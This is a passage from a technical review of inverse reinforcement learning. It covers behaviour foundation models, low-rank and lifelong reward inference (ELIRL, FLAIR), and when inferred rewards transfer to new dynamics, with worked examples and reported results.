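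In a large environment, the model compresses these visits into a product of two short vectors, F(s, a, z)·B(s′). The task vector z plays the role of the weights w. For every z, the model stores a policy π_z that picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. Training uses recordings of broad exploration without rewards. To imitate an expert, the learner then need only find the z whose policy best matches the demonstrations.

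Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues showed in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (2024) that a few demonstrations are enough for this, with no further reinforcement learning. Their approach can choose z by copying actions, matching features or inferring a reward. In a 2023 workshop version, they reported results that matched and often surpassed the best offline imitation methods, with new policies ready in seconds instead of hours. This is strong evidence for fast imitation, but in the front yard z could still represent the dawdling reward instead of the true one.

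Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues later built one of these models for whole-body control. It accepts a motion to track, a goal to reach or a reward to maximise, and performs about as well as methods trained for each task. Other work focuses on finding a better z. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the need for reward-labelled states when a user specifies a task by its reward. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, by Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), adds a quick adaptation stage after the first inference. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) refines z from reward samples and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

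According to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024), the linear link between rewards and task vectors causes "reward blurring", a loss of spatial precision. For example, a penalty on one flower bed might spread to the paving beside it. To address this, the paper proposes letting the features depend on parts of the task vector, which breaks the linear link.

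These models also assume that the dynamics never change. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, keep the trained model but choose z for the worst dynamics within a set range. They prove that if each transition distribution changes by at most ε in total variation, a distance from 0 to 1, the distribution of visited states changes by at most γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, this bound is 0.19 for ε = 0.01 and 0.95 for ε = 0.05, which is barely a limit because the distance can't exceed 1.

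Their simpler method therefore gives extra weight to states where the imitator does badly. Suppose the imitation loss is 1 in a tenth of the expert's visits and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.1. If 0.2 of the visits can shift to other states, the worst average is 0.3, and the method chooses z to reduce it. In three simulated environments, this method and a stricter variant clearly outperformed ordinary task inference under changed dynamics. But both treat the expert's old actions as correct. If wet grass makes the short cut slow, they help the robot copy the expert on wet grass, but the robot would need a reward to work out that the expert would now take the path.

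### Low rank in behaviour instead of rewards

Tran and colleagues' method infers such rewards from recordings of many agents in one environment. Its low-rank assumption, mentioned earlier, concerns *logits*, the logarithms of how much more probable each action is than a reference action a₀:

$$\Theta_i(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0\mid s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,b_j(s,a)$$

Here b_j is a shared pattern, and W_ij is its weight for task i. The *rank* of a table with one row per task is the smallest number of patterns that can build every row. The learner fits the patterns and weights together by maximising the probability of the recorded actions, with a penalty on large values. It needs no hand-written reward features.

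Tran and colleagues make the assumption about logits partly because researchers can check it against behaviour, whereas rewards are hidden. However, the assumption does not follow from a factor model of rewards. Planning several steps ahead is nonlinear, so rewards built from four components can produce logits that need more than four patterns.

To get from behaviour to rewards, the method rearranges the maximum causal entropy equations. Since log π = Q − V and Q = r + γ𝔼[V(s′)],

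$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$$

The policy does not determine V, and different choices of V give shaped versions of the same reward. Tran and colleagues settle the choice with a *normalisation*, which sets the average reward over actions in each state to a known value. In their experiments, the average over equally weighted actions is zero. V then follows from a linear equation, and the reward is a linear function L of the log-policy:

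$$r_i=L\log\pi_i$$

If the known average is not zero, it adds a constant term. In the front yard, the log-probabilities are −0.31 for the path and −1.31 for the short cut. The operator makes no further choices, so L subtracts their average, −0.81. The inferred rewards are 0.5 for the path and −0.5 for the short cut, which preserves the true difference of 1 between the routes.

A linear map has a large computational advantage. Applying L requires the learner to work out long-run consequences, which is the expensive part. Instead of doing this for each of N tasks, the learner can do it for each of the k patterns and combine the results:

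$$r_i\approx\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,L\,b_j$$

With four patterns and 128 tasks, the learner needs four solutions instead of 128. It can estimate each from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics.

The formula is approximate because logits are not quite log-probabilities. Converting them requires subtracting log Σₐ exp Θ_i(s, a) in each state, and this normaliser is not a weighted sum of shared patterns. Omitting it does no harm if actions do not affect the next state. Otherwise, actions that lead to states with different normalisers receive slightly wrong rewards. Tran and colleagues compared the approximation with the exact calculation in 12 settings. Each did better in five, with no clear difference in the other two.

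### Filling in a state that a task never visited

The table shows four operators' logits for the paved path against the shortcut. The operators differ only in how much they dislike travel time and grass, so two patterns are enough to describe their logits. Operator C has never been in the side yard.

| Operator | Front yard | Side yard | Back yard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
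| C | 2 | ? | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −2 |

In the front and back yards, C's logits equal two thirds of A's plus one third of B's. The same mixture in the side yard gives a logit of (2/3) × 0 + (1/3) × 3 = 1, so C should take the path there 73% of the time.

If B has never been in the side yard either, only A and D have been seen there. D's row is exactly twice A's, so together they reveal only one of the two patterns there, and C's missing logit could be anything. C's side-yard logit is also undetermined if C has been seen only in the front yard. Twice A's row and half of B's row both match the single known value of 2, but the first gives 0 in the side yard and the second gives 1.5. A pooled dataset therefore needs variety among the tasks that visit each state, not just many visits, and each task has to visit enough states to reveal its own mixture.

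Tran and colleagues express this requirement as a *coverage coefficient*:

$$c_0=\min_{\Delta}\ \frac{\sum_{i,s}d_{is}\,\lVert\Delta_{is}\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,s}\lVert\Delta_{is}\rVert^2}$$

where d_is is the share of the data from task i in state s, and Δ ranges over the errors that the estimator could plausibly make. If some plausible error affects only unvisited cells, the data cannot reveal it and c₀ is zero. If c₀ is positive, the error in the logits falls roughly in proportion to

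$$\frac{1}{c_0}\sqrt{\frac{k\log(N+SA)}{n}}$$

for n observations, S states and A actions, so four times as much data halves it. The theorem carries this guarantee through to the inferred reward and to the behaviour it predicts under known new dynamics.

This condition is stricter than the algebra in the table, which takes the rank as given. The theorem's estimator only penalises a continuous substitute for rank, so the theorem must also rule out errors that raise the rank. The table fails the condition even though C's logit is recoverable. In a square table with one pattern, two actions, logits of equal size and a single gap, c₀ is positive only when there are at least 38 tasks and 38 states. Tran and colleagues give a two-by-two example with a gap and a positive c₀, but the missing logit is zero and its row contains only zeros. When c₀ is zero, the guarantee does not apply, but the method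 may still work.

Their experiments support the idea that variety matters. In selected states, they deleted observations from the tasks that contributed most to one pattern. In other states, they deleted the same number of observations without regard to pattern. The targeted deletions increased the error mainly along the affected pattern, so having less data does not alone explain the increase.

### Accuracy and speed

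The main experiments used three simulations: driving on a highway, collecting coloured objects in a grid of four rooms, and choosing items from a recommender whose users tire of topics. The true rewards had four hidden features, and the method used four patterns. The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards with 128 tasks. For each task, it covers only states that were visited in other tasks but not in that one.

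| Method | Decisions per task | Highway | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared patterns | 500 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate fits | 500 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four groups | 500 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Shared patterns | 100 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Separate fits | 100 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Four groups | 100 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Shared patterns helped most in the recommender, where users tend to stay within their favourite topics. On the highway, separate fits also became fairly accurate with 500 decisions per task, because ordinary driving covers many situations. The four groups matched shared patterns there with the same amount of data, so components did not outperform groups in every case.

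Computing time grew in proportion to N^0.21, so 16 times as many tasks took about 1.8 times as long. At 128 tasks, the method was about 13 times faster than comparable separate fits on the highway, 6 times faster in the four rooms and 4 times faster in the recommender. The rewards did not become more accurate with more tasks, as the correlation hardly changed between 8 and 128 tasks in the four rooms and the recommender and fell slightly on the highway. But when the researchers froze the patterns and fitted only the weights of new tasks, learning the patterns from 128 tasks instead of 8 raised the correlation for the new tasks by about 0.15.

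Accuracy fell only gradually when k, the number of patterns, was too small. It levelled off at four patterns in the recommender but kept rising beyond four in the other two simulations, as one would expect if planning raises the rank of the logits.

Tran and colleagues also tested the rewards in a changed recommender that offered fewer items from each user's favourite topic. Policies planned with the shared-pattern rewards earned the highest return at every level of change. Their return stayed about level as they spent more time in states the user had never visited, while the return of two rival methods fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional tenth of their time in such states. The researchers ran this test only in the recommender because plausible changes to the other simulations did not push agents far enough into unfamiliar states.

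The theorem does not directly cover these results, because it applies to the exact estimator in environments with finitely many states and known dynamics, whereas the experiments use the approximation and neural networks. It also assumes that every task's true reward satisfies the same known normalisation. Two operators would violate this if one lost 1 point for every moment on the lawn and the other lost 3, whatever they did there, because their average rewards there would differ. The researchers normalised the true rewards before computing the correlations, so the scores do not test this assumption. They also used only synthetic environments, where they could set the number of reward features and make every agent follow the same dynamics. Whether the choices of real commuters or viewers have such a low rank remains untested.

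## Learning rewards for tasks that arrive one after another

Low-rank methods such as Tran and colleagues' fit their shared patterns to a fixed set of tasks. A household robot gets its tasks in sequence, perhaps loading the dishwasher this month and setting the table the next. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this problem to IRL. Their learner does not know how many tasks will come, in what order or from what distribution, and its user may test it on any earlier task at any time. (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also collects demonstrations in sequence, but to infer one reward under different dynamics.)

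### Forward and backward transfer

Let E_t be the error on task t when the learner fits it alone, and let E_t,n be the error on task t after the learner has seen n tasks in sequence. After N tasks,

$$\text{forward transfer}=E_t-E_{t,t},\qquad \text{backward transfer}=E_{t,t}-E_{t,N}$$

Forward transfer is the help a task gets from earlier tasks, and backward transfer is the help it gets from later ones. *Forgetting* is negative backward transfer. If a task's error is 5 when the task is fitted alone, 3 at its turn in the sequence and 4 at the end, forward transfer is 2 and backward transfer is −1. The learner has forgotten something but still does better than it would have without sharing between tasks. *Dream to Remember* (2026) compares the same three scores for robot policies.

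A learner could avoid forgetting by storing a separate reward for every task, but then learning one task would not help it learn another. If tasks share parameters, learning a later task can change those parameters and make the learner forget earlier tasks. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this tension between keeping old knowledge and absorbing new knowledge as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

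### How ELIRL updates its components

Mendez and colleagues' algorithm, ELIRL (Efficient Lifelong IRL), uses a factor model, θ_t = L s_t, in which the columns of the matrix L are the shared components and s_t lists task t's weights on them. When a new task arrives, ELIRL takes four steps:

1. Fit the task alone by maximum entropy IRL, which gives reward weights α_t.
2. Sample paths from the fitted model and compute the covariance H_t of their feature counts. This is the curvature of the loss at α_t.
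3. Find the weights s_t that bring L s_t close to α_t, with a penalty μ that sets unneeded weights to zero:

$$s_t=\arg\min_s\ (\alpha_t-Ls)^{\top}H_t(\alpha_t-Ls)+\mu\lVert s\rVert_1$$

4. Update L so that it fits all the tasks so far, with their weights held fixed.

The matrix H_t makes the third step ignore differences between rewards that the demonstrations do not reveal. In the front yard, the single-task fit gives the dawdling reward (+0.15 on minutes, −0.23 on grass), although the recordings determine only the difference in return between the two routes. If earlier yards have produced a component (−1, −1), ELIRL gives it a weight of 1 and recovers the true reward, apart from the effect of the penalty. With an ordinary squared distance, the weight would be only 0.04.

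For the fourth step, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda L+\frac1N\sum_t H_tL\,s_ts_t^{\top}=\frac1N\sum_t H_t\alpha_t s_t^{\top}$$

where λ penalises large components. Each task adds one term to each sum. The learner can keep both sums as running totals of fixed size, so the cost of an update does not grow with the number of tasks.

Every task still needs a full single-task fit, which requires enough demonstrations and repeated planning in a known environment. If an operator makes only one run, on the paved path, the likelihood keeps rising as the inferred gap between the routes grows, so no finite value of α_t maximizes it. A shared prior would prevent this because it would be part of the fit from the start, whereas ELIRL uses its shared components only after the fit.

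### How an old reward changes without new data

Suppose the three features are hot meals delivered, parcels delivered and squares of grass crossed. The components are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and an early task has weights (2, 0). Its reward is

$$2\,(1,0,-1)+0\,(0,1,-1)=(2,0,-2)$$

Later tasks change the first component to (1, 0, −1.5). The early task's reward becomes (2, 0, −3), although nobody has demonstrated that task again. If the task's true penalty for grass is 3, the distance between the inferred and true weights has fallen from 1 to 0, which is backward transfer. If the true penalty is 2, the distance has risen from 0 to 1, which is forgetting.

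To limit such damage, ELIRL can repeat the third step for an old task before acting on it. In the example, with equal curvature in all directions and no penalty on the weights, the new weights are about 1.65 and −0.24, and the reward is (1.65, −0.24, −2.24). If the true penalty in the reward is 2, refitting reduces the error from 1 to 0.49. If the true penalty is 3, refitting raises the error from 0 to 0.87, because it pulls the reward back towards the original, mistaken fit. With a real H_t, refitting pulls strongly only in directions where the task's own demonstrations were informative.

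Refitting takes very little time, but the learner has to store α_t and H_t for every task, so its memory use grows with the number of tasks. In Mendez and colleagues' main test, which has 217 features, H_t contains 23,653 distinct numbers, whereas the demonstrations of one task contain only 512 steps.

### ELIRL on 100 tasks

Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL on two simulated problems with 100 tasks each. Objectworld is a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects. In each task, two to four of the five colours each carry a reward between −10 and 5, which applies to the cells around objects of that colour. In the highway problem, each driver prefers the left or right lane and one of two speeds, with varying strength. The learner received 32 demonstrations per task in Objectworld and 256 on the highway, each 16 steps long. The researchers measured performance in new random environments and averaged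 the results over 20 random task orders.

After enough tasks, ELIRL inferred more accurate rewards than ordinary maximum entropy IRL, and policies based on those rewards lost less value. With refitted weights, it also outperformed Gaussian process IRL, a single-task method that can represent nonlinear rewards. The table gives the average learning time per task in seconds.

| Method | Objectworld | Highway |
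|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 16.6 | 18.3 |
| ELIRL | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| ELIRL with refitted weights | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| Gaussian process IRL | 1,008 | 392 |

Sharing therefore added about 3% to the single-task time in Objectworld and 17% on the highway. Most of the learned Objectworld components that the researchers displayed responded to several colours, so here too a component need not match a single motive.

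Backward transfer was mostly positive. The earliest tasks sometimes got worse as L changed, but refitting reduced this harm and increased the gains on other tasks. Some of the measured gain may be recovery from a poor start, since a task learned while L is still crude can initially have a larger error than if it had been learned alone. Recovery cannot explain all of the improvement, though, because the final rewards were more accurate on average than single-task rewards.

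In two further tests, ELIRL shared knowledge across 40 versions of Objectworld with different features, and it outperformed a single-task method on 50 navigation tasks with continuous movement.

One reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, doubted that the method would work with real people if it needs 32 or 256 demonstrations per task and dozens of tasks. This is a serious problem because the full sequences contain 3,200 and 25,600 demonstrations, all from simulated experts. The paper's stated aim is to reduce the number of demonstrations, but the main experiments hold that number fixed and measure accuracy instead.

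The same reviewer asked what happens if dropping an object is bad in one task and good in another. ELIRL can represent opposite preferences because a task's weights can be negative, and the same colour was good in some Objectworld tasks and bad in others. But a robot that should drop rubbish into a bin and never drop a plate needs features that distinguish the two cases, and ELIRL can only use the features it is given.

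Another reviewer pointed out that the method needs known dynamics and asked how to choose the number of components in a new domain, since Mendez and colleagues had relied on their knowledge of the simulations. Reviewers also considered the algorithm a fairly direct combination of maximum entropy IRL with an existing lifelong learning method, and one was unsure which guarantees still hold after the approximations. Mendez and colleagues claim that the algorithm converges to a local optimum of the approximate objective as the number of tasks grows, but this doesn't guarantee that the inferred rewards are correct.

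### FLAIR and new demonstrators

ELIRL handles new tasks, while FLAIR handles new people who do the same job in their own style. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, keep one reward for the common goal, plus a reward and a policy for each known strategy. Nobody labels the strategies. For each new demonstration, FLAIR does the following:

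1. Draw random sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and average the known policies' actions with those weights.
2. Run each mixture and measure how far the states it visits diverge from those in the demonstration.
3. If the best mixture's divergence is below a threshold, accept that mixture.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy and reward by adversarial IRL. Keep the new strategy only if it matches the demonstration better than the best mixture does.
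5. Update the common reward and the strategy rewards.

Averaging actions can produce useful intermediate behaviour, such as a table tennis stroke between a topspin and a slice. But if one strategy passes a pond on the left and another passes it on the right, an equal mixture may drive into the water. The second step should reject such a mixture, because the demonstrator never went there.

When FLAIR explains a demonstrator by a mixture, it gives them a set of policy weights but no reward function of their own, though their demonstration still helps to train the strategy rewards. If a stroke is 25% topspin, FLAIR trains the topspin reward to give it a return 1.39 below that of the pure topspin demonstration, because log 0.25 is −1.39. In the maximum entropy model, this makes the mixed stroke a quarter as probable as the pure one. Chen and colleagues assume this ratio rather than derive it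 from the mixing of actions, so it is best regarded as a training rule that keeps the strategy rewards distinct. In the pendulum test, removing the rule lowered the average return from −38.5 to −129.6.

FLAIR was tested on a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker, with 10 demonstrations of each and then with 100. The table gives returns (higher is better) for the 10-demonstration test and the number of strategies FLAIR created in each test.

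| | Pendulum | Lander | Walker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Return, FLAIR | −38.5 | −6,347 | −7,064 |
| Return, separate adversarial IRL | −172.7 | −7,418 | −30,637 |
| Return, earlier goal-and-style method | −166.4 | −9,895 | −74,166 |
| Strategies, 10 demonstrations | 6.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Strategies, 100 demonstrations | 17 | 10 | 6 |

FLAIR had the highest return on every problem, although its advantage over separate adversarial IRL on the lander was not statistically significant. Its advantage in reproducing individual styles was less clear, and on the walker, separate adversarial IRL gave the demonstrations a higher likelihood. When a mixture was good enough, finding it took about 78% fewer simulated episodes than training a policy to the same likelihood.

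In the larger test, 95 of the 100 demonstrations were random mixtures of five policies, which is the structure FLAIR assumes. FLAIR still created 17 strategies for the pendulum. Returns stayed high as demonstrations accumulated, but the common reward's correlation with the true reward declined slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because in adversarial IRL the reward keeps changing along with the policy it trains. FLAIR also stores the policies, so it can still perform well on old demonstrations while the reward gets worse.

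The robot experiment began with four table tennis strokes from one person. Another 28 people each demonstrated their preferred stroke, and FLAIR matched each demonstration to the closest of 20 ready-made mixtures. Participants gave the chosen mixture 66.9 out of 80 for accomplishing the task, compared with 56.6 for a policy trained from scratch on their own demonstrations. For matching their style, the scores were 96.6 and 90.0 out of 120. The reported p-value for style, 0.032, comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

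This is good evidence that mixing policies is a quick way to personalise a robot. But the experiment didn't test reward inference, because the four original policies came from copying and correcting actions. It also didn't test lifelong learning, because the robot added no new strategies while it ran.

### Continual reward learning since 2025

Recent work has added little to lifelong IRL, and most new results concern related problems. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, still lists continual learning as a direction for future research because current methods often assume a fixed dataset and reward model.

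*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) comes closest. Its robot learns from expert videos to estimate its progress on a task, earns reward for increasing that estimate, and replays old experience to limit forgetting. After three tasks, its average success rate was 74.1%, compared with 73.1% for an agent that retrained on all past data, a difference within the reported variation. Tan and colleagues measured how well the robot retained its policies, but not how well it retained the learned rewards. The reward formula they print is also pure potential shaping, so any preference for finishing the task has to come from runs that end with a high progress estimate.

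*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) separates forgetting in the reward model from forgetting in the policy. It trained an agent on a sequence of tasks and replayed old data throughout. For a task that the policy always forgot, the reward model kept 99% to 106% of its ability to tell success from failure across three runs. If that carries over to IRL, replay may protect a reward better than a policy. But this agent observed its rewards directly rather than inferring them from behaviour.

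Values learned through preference training can also weaken during later training. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a language model learned first from harmlessness comparisons and then from helpfulness comparisons. The second stage reduced its average margin in favour of harmless answers from 0.925 to 0.707. Other pairs of objectives showed little change or even positive transfer, so the damage depends on what the model learns next. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model for generated images to newer image generators, using a training method intended to preserve its earlier predictions.

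*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) trains one model on demonstrations of three tasks in sequence and reports that the model keeps its performance on the earlier tasks. The training objective is equivalent to maximising a reward implied by the demonstrations, but the method produces a policy and no separate reward function.

A learner should sometimes forget an old reward because the user's preferences have changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) stores a user's preferences in an explicit memory and revises them when they change. Mendez and colleagues' problem definition doesn't cover this case, because every old task keeps its original reward.

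### A late task that needs a new component

Suppose the components are still (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and an operator late in the sequence gains 1 point for each meal, parcel and square of grass. The single-task fit finds the correct weights, (1, 1, 1). But these weights are at right angles to both components, so with equal curvature in all directions the best weights s_t are (0, 0), and ELIRL replaces the correct reward with one that is zero everywhere.

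The method also learns nothing from a task whose weights s_t are all zero, because both terms that a task adds to the running totals contain s_t. Later tasks with the same reward would therefore fail in the same way. A reward that is only partly new does change L, but one task among N has little influence on the average, and any change to L also alters the rewards of old tasks.

If L s_t is far from the single-task fit α_t, the learner could use α_t for the task and add it to L as a new component. Old tasks would have zero weight on that component, so their rewards would stay the same. To avoid adding a component for every noisy fit, the learner could multiply the remaining squared distance, weighted by H_t, by the number of demonstrations, and add a component only if the result is much larger than noise would produce. With three features and two components, noise alone gives an average of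 about 1 under the maximum entropy model. In the example, 32 demonstrations give 96, which is far too large to be noise. ELIRL has no such test and keeps the number of components fixed.

Mendez and colleagues' experiments were very unlikely to reveal this failure, because the later tasks mostly recombined colours from earlier ones. This was true even when they tested components learned from as few as 10 tasks on all 100. If each task is equally likely to involve two, three or four colours, a given colour is absent from the first 10 tasks with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that shared knowledge helps less when tasks are very diverse or numerous.

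FLAIR can add a strategy, so it handles a late demonstrator with new behaviour better. However, it decides whether to add one by comparing behaviour. For the operator who avoids the lawn because of the dog, it may accept an existing strategy that avoids grass and never learn a new reward. It also assumes that all demonstrators share one goal, so the reward of a demonstrator doing a different job could distort the common reward.

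## Whether an inferred reward holds in a new environment

A learner that stores rewards for later use, as ELIRL does, needs them to remain correct when the environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this requirement to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasting. A model fitted to people's past decisions can fail once a new economic policy changes their circumstances, so a forecaster needs to know the rewards behind those decisions.

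Most of the methods described so far pool demonstrations of different rewards under the same dynamics. This helps when data are scarce, but it does not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Demonstrations of one reward under different dynamics can remove it. PEMIRL's reward still worked after a barrier moved, but in general an inferred reward is not guaranteed to work in a changed environment.

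### A reward for turning left

Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left to X or right to Y. From either place, both of its actions return it to the junction. Its operator's true reward is 10 each time the robot leaves X and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 more than turning right.

Potential shaping, with a potential of 10 at X and 0 elsewhere, adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for turning left and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving X. The subtraction comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 9 and the two cancel. The shaped reward is 9 for turning left and 0 for everything else, including visits to X. The operator's behaviour fits this reward exactly as well as it fits the true one.

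Then somebody swaps the roads, so left leads to Y and right leads to X. The true reward now favours turning right, but the shaped reward still gives 9 points for turning left. A robot trained on the shaped reward goes to Y every time. It loses 9 points on every round trip, for a discounted total of 9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 47.

Let D be the true discounted advantage of going to X in the new layout. The shaping adds 9 to the left turn and subtracts 9 from the right turn, so the left turn scores 18 − D higher under the learned reward. The robot therefore wrongly turns left whenever D is between 0 and 18.

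This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping never changes the best behaviour, because their shaped rewards depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. With such a reward, the bonus for reaching X would move to the right turn along with X. A reward that depends only on the state and action would leave the bonus on the left turn, which used to lead to X. A learner could infer rewards that depend on the next state, but the operator never reached Y by turning left, so the demonstrations give no information about that step.

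### Why more rewards do not help

Tran and colleagues' formula for obtaining a reward from a policy, r = log π + V − γ𝔼[V(s′)], contains an unknown value V for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of V gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. At the junction, the reward consists of six numbers, one for each of two actions in three states. The two action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the operator's policy supplies only three numbers and leaves three free.

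If 100 operators with 100 different rewards use the same junction, the learner has 600 unknown numbers and 300 known ones. Some operators prefer X and others prefer Y, but for each operator, a preference for the place explains the choices as well as a preference for the turn. Sharing reward components across operators does not help, because a model with components for "visits to X" and "visits to Y" fits no better than one with components for "left turns" and "right turns". Pooling the operators' data can reveal how an operator would choose in states they never visited, but it cannot distinguish these two models, because both predict the same choices.

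Knowing the form of the reward can help. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the robot's location, it can rule out a reward for turning left. It still cannot tell how much of the reward comes from the junction and how much from X and Y together, because the robot always alternates between the junction and either X or Y, whatever it does.

As with the two yards, a shared prior can supply the missing information if other tasks had dynamics that separate the place from the turn.

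### Two layouts and the rank condition

Suppose instead that the learner watches the same operator in both layouts. To make the choices less extreme, let X be worth only 1 point more than Y. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the log-odds of turning left are 0.9 before the swap and −0.9 after it, so the operator turns left 71% of the time before the swap and 29% of the time after it.

A preference for left turns would raise the figures before and after the swap by the same amount. A preference for X raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount. Half the sum of the two figures is therefore the reward for turning left, which is 0, and half the difference is the discounted advantage of X, which is 0.9.

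Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two demonstrators share a reward but have sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant, which does not affect choices when the task continues indefinitely. "Sufficiently different" means that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that shaping can produce in both environments.

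Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a calculation:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

Here T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in environments 1 and 2, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each state's unknown value in each environment. Its rank must be 2|S| − 1 because no behaviour can reveal the constant.

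At the junction, the required rank is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, but the original and swapped layouts give only 4. They determine the difference in reward between X and Y, but not how reward is divided between the junction and the other two places. If the second layout also lets the robot wait at X, the rank rises to 5 and only a constant remains unknown.

The condition is often easy to meet in simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held for a grid of 100 squares in which the robot moved at random 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. In the same grid, two experts with different discount factors were enough even when the dynamics stayed the same.

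However, some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many experts are observed. This happens if the state includes an *exogenous variable*, which nobody's actions affect. For example, nobody controls the weather, so an extra 5 points for every minute of rain would not change anybody's choices. This ambiguity matters only if a new environment gives the agent some control over the variable.

Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular new environment, which is that demonstrations there would not narrow down the reward any further. In the junction example, demonstrations in the original and swapped layouts are enough for the reward to transfer to a third layout where a left turn leads to X only 70% of the time, but not to one where the robot can wait at X.

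One test used a grid with changing winds, which had 400 combinations of place and wind direction. Four experts with different wind distributions were enough for the inferred reward to transfer to any other wind distribution, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of company investment, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799 because productivity varied independently of investment. The inferred reward still transferred to a much more volatile economy. When the learner also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two experts determined the reward completely.

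### When the learner has limited data

These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. When the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be nearly useless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, which have rewards of 1 and 0 per step, and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action makes the agent slightly more likely to stay in the zero-reward state.

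The rank condition holds no matter how small that effect is. Suppose the effect is one percentage point. The expert then chooses the harmful action 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would choose it 50.2% of the time. A learner would need to observe this choice about 200,000 times to tell the two apart with 98% reliability. If the learner inferred the opposite reward and the agent later gained full control over the next state, the agent would choose the good state 29% of the time instead of 71%.

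Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that leave behaviour there unchanged, and these sets are flat, like lines or planes. Both contain the constants. The angle θ between them, once the learner sets the constants aside, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. If the inferred reward makes each expert's behaviour optimal to within ε̂, the loss in any new environment is at most

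$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where c depends on the problem. An angle of 10° makes this limit 66 times as large as an angle of 90°. For demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model, c can also be extremely small. With four actions and a discount of 0.9, one factor in the limit is 4¹², or about 17 million. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which environments to compare than to how many demonstrations to collect. A second theorem covers a learner with a single expert, whose inferred reward transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics.

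Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested how the angle affects transfer on a windy grid, with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. Each expert gave between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger winds made the experts' environments differ more, and the inferred rewards transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions rearranged.

### Letting the learner choose the environments

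Collecting demonstrations usually costs more than moving a wall, so a learner could save effort by choosing where the expert performs the task. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first considered a learner that can create any dynamics it likes, with an expert who never makes mistakes. The learner proceeds in two stages:

1. Let the expert choose between pairs of states, and eliminate candidates until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
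2. For every other state, let the expert choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Change the odds until the two options are equally attractive.

Each choice by the expert halves the range of possible values, as in the later search by Amin and colleagues. If the expert shows a choice in every state, 21 environments are enough to find the values of 100 states to within 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. Only the zero point and the scale remain unknown.

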